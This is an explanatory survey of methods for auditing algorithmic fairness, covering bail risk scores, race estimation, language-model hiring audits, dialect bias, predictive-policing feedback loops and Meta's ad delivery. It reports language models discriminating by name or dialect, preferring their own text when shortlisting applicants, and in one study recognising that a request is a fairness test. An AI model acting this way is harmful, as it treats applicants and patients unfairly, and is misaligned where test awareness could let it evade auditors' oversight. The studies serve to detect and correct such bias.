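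In Broward County, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were re-arrested for violence. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies detaining defendants whose risk is above 25%. They calculate that to equalise false positive rates with the least overall harm, a court would have to detain White defendants above 17% and Black defendants only above 31%. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its explanation makes sense only in this order.) The court would then detain some White defendants unnecessarily and release some dangerous Black defendants. Violent crime mostly happens between people who know each other, so the victims of those released would often be Black too.

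A designer can also equalise false positive rates by making the tool worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel blended the scores of high-risk and low-risk Black defendants until the false positive rates matched. The blended score ranked a Black defendant who reoffended above one who did not 57% of the time, down from 76%, while a coin toss would do so 50% of the time. A court using such a score would choose which Black defendants to detain largely by chance, rather than detaining the most dangerous. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required equal error rates in pretrial tools, according to the later version of the paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, but it did not pass.

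They don't think calibration guarantees fairness either. A bank using a calibrated score can accidentally refuse reliable borrowers because their credit files are thin. It could also do this on purpose by ignoring income and credit history and scoring everyone by postcode alone. If Black and White residents of the same postcode default equally often, these scores would be calibrated by race. If Black applicants also tend to live in postcodes with more defaults, the bank could use the scores to refuse nearly all of them. An examiner should therefore ask what information the designer left out, even when a score is calibrated.

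The case for a single cut-off assumes that a mistake harms everyone equally and that the risk estimates are accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detention might do more damage in Black communities, which could justify different cut-offs. Even if both assumptions hold, people who would not have reoffended are still detained more often in one group than in the other, through no fault of their own. Whether that is unfair is a moral question that statistics cannot settle.

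Which measure matters most may depend on what happens to the people a tool flags. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest that equal false negative rates matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look, where the main harm is missing someone. Equal false positive rates matter most for detention, and calibration matters most for a score that a doctor reads with one threshold in mind. Chouldechova argues that equal selection rates make more sense in hiring or university admissions than in predicting crime.

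### When the base rates are in doubt

All these arguments depend on the recorded base rates being accurate. But the COMPAS figures count arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, every measure that uses outcomes can be misleading.

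In the earlier example of two groups of released prisoners, 400 of every 1,000 people in each group reoffend, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in heavily patrolled Group A but only 30% in Group B. If a tool flags 240 reoffenders and 120 other people in each group, it treats the groups identically, with a true precision of 67%. An auditor who has only arrest records will find that 120 of the 360 people flagged in Group A were arrested, an apparent precision of 33%, compared with 72 of 360, or 20%, in Group B. The auditor may conclude that the tool is biased against Group B. Correcting this apparent bias would mean flagging more people in the heavily policed group or fewer in the other. Equal precision on arrest records, which was Northpointe's defence, is therefore weak evidence of fairness if policing is uneven.

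Equalising base rates in the data does not necessarily remove disparities between groups. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The groups then appeared equal on the standard measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

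A separate objection is that base rates can be accurate and still reflect injustice. People may reoffend more because discrimination has left them with fewer jobs and worse schools. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, but reply that the estimate of a person's present risk can still be accurate, and that altering the score may not produce better policy. That is a good argument against falsifying a score, but the court must still decide how to use an accurate one. A high risk of reoffending can be a reason to offer someone drug treatment or a job as well as a reason to detain them.

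### Measuring gaps without group records

ProPublica could use the sheriff's record of each defendant's race, but many lenders and agencies have no such record. American analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead. Census figures show what share of people with a given surname belong to each racial group, and analysts adjust that share for where the person lives.

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The analyst multiplies 0.4 by 3 to get 1.2, and 0.6 by 1 to get 0.6. The estimated chance that this person is Black is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. The method assumes that, within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

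If the analyst then labels each person with their most likely race, the mistakes tend to shrink the measured gap. Suppose 80% of the people labelled Black are Black, and so are 10% of those labelled White. If lenders approve White applicants ten percentage points more often than Black applicants, the measured gap will be only seven points (10 × (0.8 − 0.1)). Greenwald and colleagues found this kind of error in small-business lending.

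Mistakes can also exaggerate a gap. The method is most likely to recognise Black people who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If lenders refuse people there more often for reasons other than race, such as lower incomes, the people labelled Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole. Instead of assigning labels, analysts can use the probabilities directly and report a range for the gap, as Elzayn and colleagues did for tax audits. If the range includes zero, there may be no gap.

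An analyst can infer little about disability or sexual orientation from names and addresses, and cannot use them to establish an individual complainant's race. Estimates for small groups, such as older women from one minority, are very uncertain. The method is also awkward for a tool that uses postcodes as an input, because the analyst then estimates race from the same information the tool uses to calculate the score. An organisation that needs firmer answers can ask a sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily, or ask a statistics office to calculate group totals, as the Dutch auditors did.

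### Using lenient judges to recover missing outcomes

Even with perfect records of race, anyone examining a bail tool faces the problem of selective labels, because a court can observe how defendants behave after release only if it releases them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) addressed this problem in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* using New York City, where cases are assigned to bail judges more or less at random.

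Because of this, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more of them than others. A judge who released everyone would see how all defendants behave. No such judge exists, so the researchers estimated what one would have seen. Suppose that 24% of defendants released by judges with a 70% release rate miss court or get arrested, and that the figure is 28% for judges who release 80% and 32% for those who release 90%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 36% for all defendants, including those who were detained.

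Arnold and colleagues did this separately for Black and White defendants, using 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. They estimated that 43.6% of Black defendants and 34.6% of White defendants would miss court or be arrested if released. They then trained a model on released defendants, without race or sex as inputs, and set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that the judges released. They extended a second set of lines to estimate how often the model would recommend release for people who would miss court or be arrested.

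The model recommended release for White defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was still 7.9 points. A simpler model, similar to a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

Most of the gap came from defendants who would have misbehaved. The published estimates imply that the model recommended release for about 65% of these defendants who were White, but only 49% of those who were Black. Among defendants who would have behaved well, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. An examiner who compared only defendants who would have behaved well could have missed most of the disparity.

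Selective labels mattered little here. An ordinary calculation using only released defendants gave a gap only 1.2 points smaller. The difference was probably small partly because New York released nearly three-quarters of its defendants, so relatively few outcomes were missing. A lender that refuses most applicants could not count on such a small error.

The method requires decision makers who receive cases almost at random and differ in leniency. Benefits examiners or doctors could also meet this condition. The method cannot correct for uneven policing, because it still counts an arrest as misconduct. It also does not resolve the dispute about measures. Arnold and colleagues define discrimination as unequal treatment of people who would behave the same way, a form of the error-rate test. Corbett-Davies and Goel would expect a gap on this test whenever risk differs between groups, even if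 everyone faces the same cut-off.

The same approach can measure discrimination by the judges themselves. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) attributed two-thirds of the gap in New York's release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use race to estimate risk.

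## Testing language models that screen people

When a language model screens job applicants, the employer gives it a job advert, an application and an instruction, and the model returns a word or a number. An examiner can test the model from outside with a correspondence audit, submitting applications that are identical except for a detail that signals group membership, such as a name.

### Audits of human recruiters

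Researchers developed these audits to study people. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, each with a name common among either White or Black Americans. Employers called back about 9.7% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger test, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 companies, and found a smaller gap of 2.1 percentage points.

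Audits that vary the name on a résumé measure the reaction to everything the name suggests, including social class, and not to race alone. Audits of human recruiters also have to compare average responses, because a recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice. A model that handles each request separately has no record of the first résumé when it processes the second, so an examiner can submit résumés that are identical except for the name and compare the answers pair by pair.

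### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this test to 14 models. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview.

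The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. Only the other 1,396 pairs affect the gap in callback rates. In 953 of them the model accepted the White-named applicant and rejected the Black-named one, and in 443 it did the reverse. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be like a coin toss. About 698 would go each way, and chance would typically move that number by about 19. The actual count of 953 is 255 away. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers, expresses this as a single number, where b and c are the two counts:

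χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 6.6 less than 1% of the time. The four pairs made for one advert are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole adverts and got a range of 1.8 to 2.4 points.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names.

| Gap in callback rates | Models |
|---|---|
| 2.1 points in favour of White-sounding names | GPT-3.5-turbo |
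| 0.6 to 3.0 points in favour of Black-sounding names | GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma-4-31B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-397B, GLM-5.1, Llama-3.1-8B |
| About 0.4 points in favour of Black-sounding names, not significant after correction for 14 tests | Gemini-2.5-flash, Grok-4.1-fast |
| No detectable gap | Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini |

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Claude 3 Haiku had the 5.8-point gap but no detectable racial gap, so a model that passes a test for racial bias still needs to be tested for sex bias.

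Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare versions of a model trained in different ways. They also say that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the human one, which they put at 1.6 percentage points after adjusting for employer and occupation. This comparison is not very informative on its own, because a gap of the same size matters more when callbacks are rare. The audit also does not cover commercial products, such as the software at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*, which may use other models and instructions.

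### How small a gap a test can detect

A finding of no gap is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) addressed this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* by sending 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. They took 12 invented applications or cases for each of three domains (hiring, lending and emergency medical triage) and put 40 different names on each. The models rated them from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four at a time.

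In an earlier study, Martin Lukk found that models allocating charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. This prompted Vohra and Ravikiran to plan 36 comparisons to see whether the same happened elsewhere. At the usual 5% threshold, that many tests would produce about two false positives by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, no gap was statistically significant.

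The table gives their results for Black-named and White-named job applicants. The detection limit is the smallest gap the test would find 80% of the time.

| Task | Detection limit | Estimated gap (positive favours Black-named applicants) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decision | 0.47 percentage points | −0.2 | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.064 points | +0.047 | +0.002 to +0.092 |
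| Ranking of four, with extra data | 0.074 places | +0.008 | −0.044 to +0.060 |

A gap in decisions as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's would have been easy to detect. The rankings for lending and triage were less precise, with detection limits of 0.13 and 0.23 places, so they could have missed a gap of the size Lukk reported (0.067 places). Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to test their method. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

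Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, and an auditor can mistake this variation for discrimination. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) made this mistake in an early draft of *AgentFairBench* and later calculated its size. They compared the range of scores across six groups with the difference between the scores from two identical requests. But the range of six random scores is larger, on average, than the difference between two, and about 2.25 times as large if the scores are normally distributed. If the scores from two identical requests typically differ by 4 points, the scores from six will span about 9 points without any discrimination. The draft reported a ratio of about 2.4, nearly all of it due to this error.

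With the correction in place, they analysed 7,909 decisions by Llama 3.1 8B and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable). They tested 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt. In four of them, all in hiring, scores differed by group more consistently than expected by chance. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of these tests, Sonnet advanced 50% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule. However, that test used only 24 invented profiles, each judged twice, so the gap is seven decisions out of 48. Each group also had only five names, so the effect could come from those particular names.

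### When a model can tell that it is a test

Putting identical applications side by side can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When the request contained four copies of one application under names associated with different races, the models chose "a test of fairness" from a list of options every time, and described it that way in their own words 89% of the time.

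The models also ranked all four copies equally every time. This is weak evidence about the effect of race, because the instructions allowed ties and the models also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore built disguised sets, in which the applications varied in quality and the names were rotated so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level. In free-text answers, the models labelled only 2% of these sets as fairness tests. When the researchers offered a list of options, the models labelled 70% of them as fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of sets with no racial contrast, so the list probably prompted the answer. These answers show how a model labels a request afterwards, not whether recognising a test changed its decision.

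The order of the applications mattered about as much as the names. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places. On a common scale, this was about twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically may therefore repeatedly give people whose surnames come early in the alphabet a small advantage, which shuffling the list would remove.

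Even careful auditors can accidentally create a gap in ratings. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, Black names appeared more often on weaker applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 rating points. The penalty disappeared when they compared ratings of the same applications.

### Dialect instead of names

Tests that signal race through dialect have found much larger gaps. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared models' responses to text in African American English and Standard American English. They tested GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, RoBERTa and T5, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*. Gupta, in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, writes that such models produced words like "brilliant" and "ambitious" when asked directly about Black people,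 but words like "suspicious" and "ignorant" when given text in the dialect with no mention of race. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested how names and dialect affect the judgments of 19 models. These were eight OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, three Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash models, Grok-3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B, GLM-4.5-Air and Mistral Large. On average, the models judged people with Black names hireable 3.1 percentage points more often than people with White names in otherwise identical texts. But they judged people who introduced themselves in African American English hireable 30.5 points less often than people who gave the same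 information in Standard American English. All 19 models showed both patterns.

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see, such as a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily". A penalty for dialect is harder to identify. The study did not test this explanation. Training data may also contribute. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that the dialect makes up less than 0.2% of documents in major training datasets, and that the models developers use to score answers during training tend to give it lower scores.

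African American English has consistent rules, so its grammar is not evidence of poor education. Still, the 30.5-point gap may not predict what happens in hiring. It comes from 15 pairs of short introductions into which Törnberg systematically inserted features of the dialect, and many people who speak it would write a résumé in standard English. The risk of bias is probably greater where a model reads chat messages or transcripts of spoken interviews.

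Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond hiring and the United States. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative traits relevant to housing. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) found larger gaps when models compared tweets in the two American dialects directly than when they judged one tweet at a time. Extra training reduced some of the gaps in the one-at-a-time judgments, but did not consistently reduce them in direct comparisons.

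### Why the results differ

Different cues for the same group can produce opposite results even in one model. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who used a single cue would have reached a conclusion that contradicted the majority of cues about 32% of the time.

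One reason is that some cues are weak. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to infer users' race from their names, it identified Black users only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names. A model can therefore pass a name test because the names conveyed little about race. Dialect also changes the wording of the request. OLMo2 had the largest dialect gaps of the three models even though it never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, so it was probably reacting to the language rather than to an inferred race.

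The job advert can matter as much as the applicant. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) stated a candidate's race or sex outright and asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited that candidate. The models were Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 8B, Phi 3 Mini and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. One set of adverts welcomed under-represented candidates, and another used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit".

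| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 |

Non-White candidates' scores fell furthest when adverts used "cultural fit" wording instead of inclusive wording. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty, but White candidates had the lowest average score with both kinds of advert, so the "cultural fit" wording mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had produced. Women scored 0.42 points higher than men when adverts stressed cooperation and 0.13 points lower when adverts stressed competition. An audit that uses only one style of advert could miss either gap.

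A test may miss bias if the model can copy its answer from the prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) first gave four models medical cases that included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the models copied that rating every time, so no racial gap could appear. The researchers then removed the rating and tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of gpt-oss, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Ministral, DeepSeek, GLM and Beam.

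None of the study's 1,386 comparisons by race and sex were statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons across the whole study. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the results ruled out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point out of ten. The opioid results were less certain, and gaps of up to about 16 percentage points remained possible. An earlier study had found gaps on the same set of cases with GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the choice of model matters. Even when the patients were all White men and the cases were the same, the share of responses that recommended the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

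These results apply only to the models and prompts tested. An employer needs to test the exact version it plans to use, with its own instructions and job adverts and with more than one cue. It needs to repeat the test whenever any of these change.

### Models that favour their own writing

Screening can also disadvantage people for reasons unrelated to race or sex. Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés, and employers use them to read those résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés written by people before such tools became common. Each of nine models wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then chose between its own summary and the original.

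The researchers measured self-preference as the share of choices in which a model picked its own text minus the share in which it picked the person's. After they adjusted for features of the writing such as length and vocabulary, GPT-4o scored 82%, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. GPT-4-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5-72B and Llama 3.3-70B also scored at least 67%, while Mistral-7B scored 28% and Llama 3.2-3B about 12%. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own text too, and only the smallest model, Llama 3.2-1B, did not.

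Better writing does not seem to explain the preference. Xu and colleagues asked people to compare some of the summaries, and the three models in this check usually chose their own summaries even when people preferred the human-written ones. But the models may favour machine-written prose in general rather than their own. GPT-4o, for example, chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not.

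To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates' original résumés and the same five résumés with summaries written by the screening model, which then chose four of the ten for interviews. An unbiased model would choose two of each type on average. Résumés with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Applicants rarely know which model an employer uses, so they cannot easily protect themselves. If older or disabled applicants use language models less, the preference could also produce a disparate impact.

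Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the second, they added two small models, Llama 3.2-1B and 3B, and took a majority vote.

| Self-preference | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| With the instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| With the majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

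The vote looks better than the instruction, but adding random votes would also reduce the bias. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, GPT-4o's self-preference would fall from 82% to 41%, because the coins would agree half the time and then decide the result at random. An employer should therefore check that the panel still picks good candidates. The employer could also leave out the opening summary and give the model only the applicant's work history, education and skills, although applicants can use AI to write those sections too.

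## Following the tool into use

A tool can pass every test described so far and still produce unequal results once people act on it. Its output may change what an organisation records, or pass through other software and staff who treat groups differently. To find such effects, an examiner has to follow cases from first contact to final decision, then check which ones enter the data for the next round.

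### How patrols create their own evidence

Some police forces send patrols to places where software predicts crimes will happen. The software then uses the offences those patrols discover to make its next predictions. This is a feedback loop, in which a tool's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records start with 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. Every day the only patrol goes to the district with more recorded offences and records one more there. After 100 days the count is 160 to 40. The first district now appears to have four times as much crime, and the police have learned nothing about the second because nobody has patrolled it.

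Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this effect in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran the city's police records of drug crime through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold such software to American police. The algorithm, adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks, assumes that each crime temporarily makes another one nearby more likely. For comparison, Lum and Isaac used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived. Drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-White, low-income areas as in the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

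The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents. This gap came from the existing records alone, before any feedback was added. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The forecasts then concentrated more and more on the places the algorithm had already picked.

Some readers objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime, and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the simulation used drug crime because the health survey measured drug use independently of the police. She added that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near a user's home. Still, police find drug possession mostly by looking for it, so the simulation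 shows the feedback loop under conditions that favour it.

### What the loop model assumes

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the loop mathematically, using a model like an urn that holds one ball for each recorded offence, red for one district and black for the other. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which district gets the only patrol, and the ball is put back. If the patrol discovers an offence, another ball of the same colour is added. A district with 60% of the records therefore gets the patrol on about 60% of days.

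If the districts have equal crime, the model does not correct the early skew. From a start of 60 and 40, the first district's share of the records usually settles between 50% and 70%, and on average it stays at 60%. When the patrol always went to the district with more records, the skew grew, but here it does not grow on average. Even a slight difference in crime rates, however, produces an extreme skew. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding an offence in the first district and an 11% chance in the second, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second.

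The skew can take an extremely long time to develop. If each district starts with 50 records and the police never delete any, the second district would typically receive 90% of patrols only after more than 100 billion recorded offences. The skew grows faster if the software forgets old records, as PredPol's does, or if crime rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland areas that should have received 57% and 43% of patrols, and gradually removed old records. Over 1,000 simulated days, nearly all the patrols shifted to the first area.

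Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports count as much as patrol discoveries, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, which is close to the correct 57%. This assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely to report crime.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that discards discovered offences in proportion to how often police patrol the area. Suppose patrols spend 90 days in one district and 10 in the other, and find one offence a day. The police would discard 90% of the records from the first district and 10% from the second, leaving nine from each. The correction requires at least occasional patrols everywhere, so it could not help in the example where nobody visits the second district.

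### Evidence from real policing

PredPol argued that its software could not discriminate in the way critics feared because it used no data on race. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation, tested this by analysing predictions the company had sent to police. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), the investigation found that the software often made many times more predictions for neighbourhoods that were not mostly White. The predictions were unequal, but we cannot tell from them how much of the inequality came from feedback and how much from real differences in crime or in how often victims report it.

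A field trial in Los Angeles offers better evidence about what patrols do. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined arrests in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with 20 small target areas. An algorithm picked the areas on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know which kind of map they had.

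The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested were about the same under both kinds of map, and total arrests did not rise. Inside the target areas, however, there were 326 arrests on the algorithm's days, compared with 169 on the other days, after adjusting for the number of days. Arrests of Black people there were 182 compared with 82, and arrests of White people were 32 compared with 20. The difference in racial shares was small enough to be due to chance. The algorithm's areas also had more reported crime, and arrests per reported crime were no higher there.

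The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not add a racial gap in arrests. It is weaker evidence about whether either kind of map was fair, because the analysts may have had the same bias as the algorithm. It also did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the algorithm and so had an interest in the result, but the random choice of maps makes their finding harder to dismiss.

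The trial also differed from the loop model in two ways. The algorithm used reports of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report, rather than offences that officers discover on patrol. Patrols may also have deterred crime. At the average amount of patrol time, reported crime fell by 7.4% on the algorithm's days and 3.5% on the analysts' days, though the difference could be due to chance. If patrols prevent offences, a heavily patrolled district will generate fewer new reports, which would weaken the loop.

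*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trial did not test the effects of long use. The researchers simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore with PredPol's method and with ordinary "hot spots" policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. Both methods produced feedback loops, which in some scenarios drew patrols towards White neighbourhoods. PredPol's method was more accurate in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five.

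In the simulation, each officer has a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the neighbourhood, which exaggerates how much patrols discover. Its comparison is still useful, because a police force that drops its software will probably go back to maps of past crime. Reported crime is also distorted. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, based on Bogotá, in which districts where victims seldom called the police had fewer predicted hot spots than their crime rates warranted. A force that relies on reports may therefore neglect people who distrust it.

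### Job adverts that reach only some people

People who never see a vacancy cannot apply for it, so they will not appear in the employer's records. On Facebook, an advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see an advert, and the platform then decides which of those users are shown it. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) found that the platform's decision can produce a skewed audience even when the advertiser targets everyone alike.

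The researchers spent more than $8,500 on adverts, including some for 11 types of job. The job adverts had the same target audience, budget and timing, and differed only in their content and the page they linked to. The audience reached was as much as 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. For housing adverts, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to 72%.

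Facebook holds an instant auction each time it can show someone an advert. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click, and the platform predicts that a man has a 2.2% chance of clicking and a woman a 1.8% chance. Leaving quality aside, the advert is worth 4.4 cents for the man and 3.6 cents for the woman. If the best rival advert is worth 4 cents for each of them, this small difference in predicted interest means that only the man sees the job.

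The price of reaching people also affects who sees an advert. Ali and colleagues ran the same advert with different budgets and found that the audience was more than 55% male at the lowest budgets and less than 45% male at high ones. Their explanation is that other advertisers compete harder for women, so a small budget reaches mostly men.

To find out when the skew begins, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still showed the "male" squares to more men. Users' responses to the pictures could not have caused this, so the platform had probably classified the images automatically. The researchers tested only their own adverts, so these results cannot show how large the skew is for job adverts in general.

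### What changed at Meta

In June 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a US Justice Department case accusing it of discrimination in housing adverts. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed. According to the Justice Department, Meta also stopped using a tool that helped housing advertisers find certain audiences, and built a Variance Reduction System to correct the delivery of housing adverts.

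The system compares the people who see an advert with those eligible to see it, weighted by how many adverts of any kind they normally see. If women would normally account for 50% of views and the advert gives them 60%, the variance is 10%. The system raises or lowers bids to reduce the variance. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The settlement required the variance by race to be no more than 10% for 81% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views. The Justice Department announced that a court would oversee compliance until 27 June 2026.

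Imana and colleagues tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical adverts and labelling one advert in each pair as housing. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the adverts run with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In several tests of a hair-product advert, both the over-served and the under-served group saw less of it. Meta could probably have avoided this, since the researchers reached more people in every group by splitting the advertiser's budget between groups.

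The settlement's definition of success also has gaps. It counts views rather than people, so showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It lets Meta miss the target for 19% of adverts, whatever their size. Imana and colleagues used data on political adverts as a guide and calculated that the largest 19% could account for 79% of all views.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but it had little effect on them in the researchers' test. The audience for a hair-product advert was 60–65% Black without the system, 55–60% when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit advert, and 43–44% when they labelled it as housing. They tested only one advert, three times for each label, but the pattern suggests that Meta did more where it had a legal target to meet.

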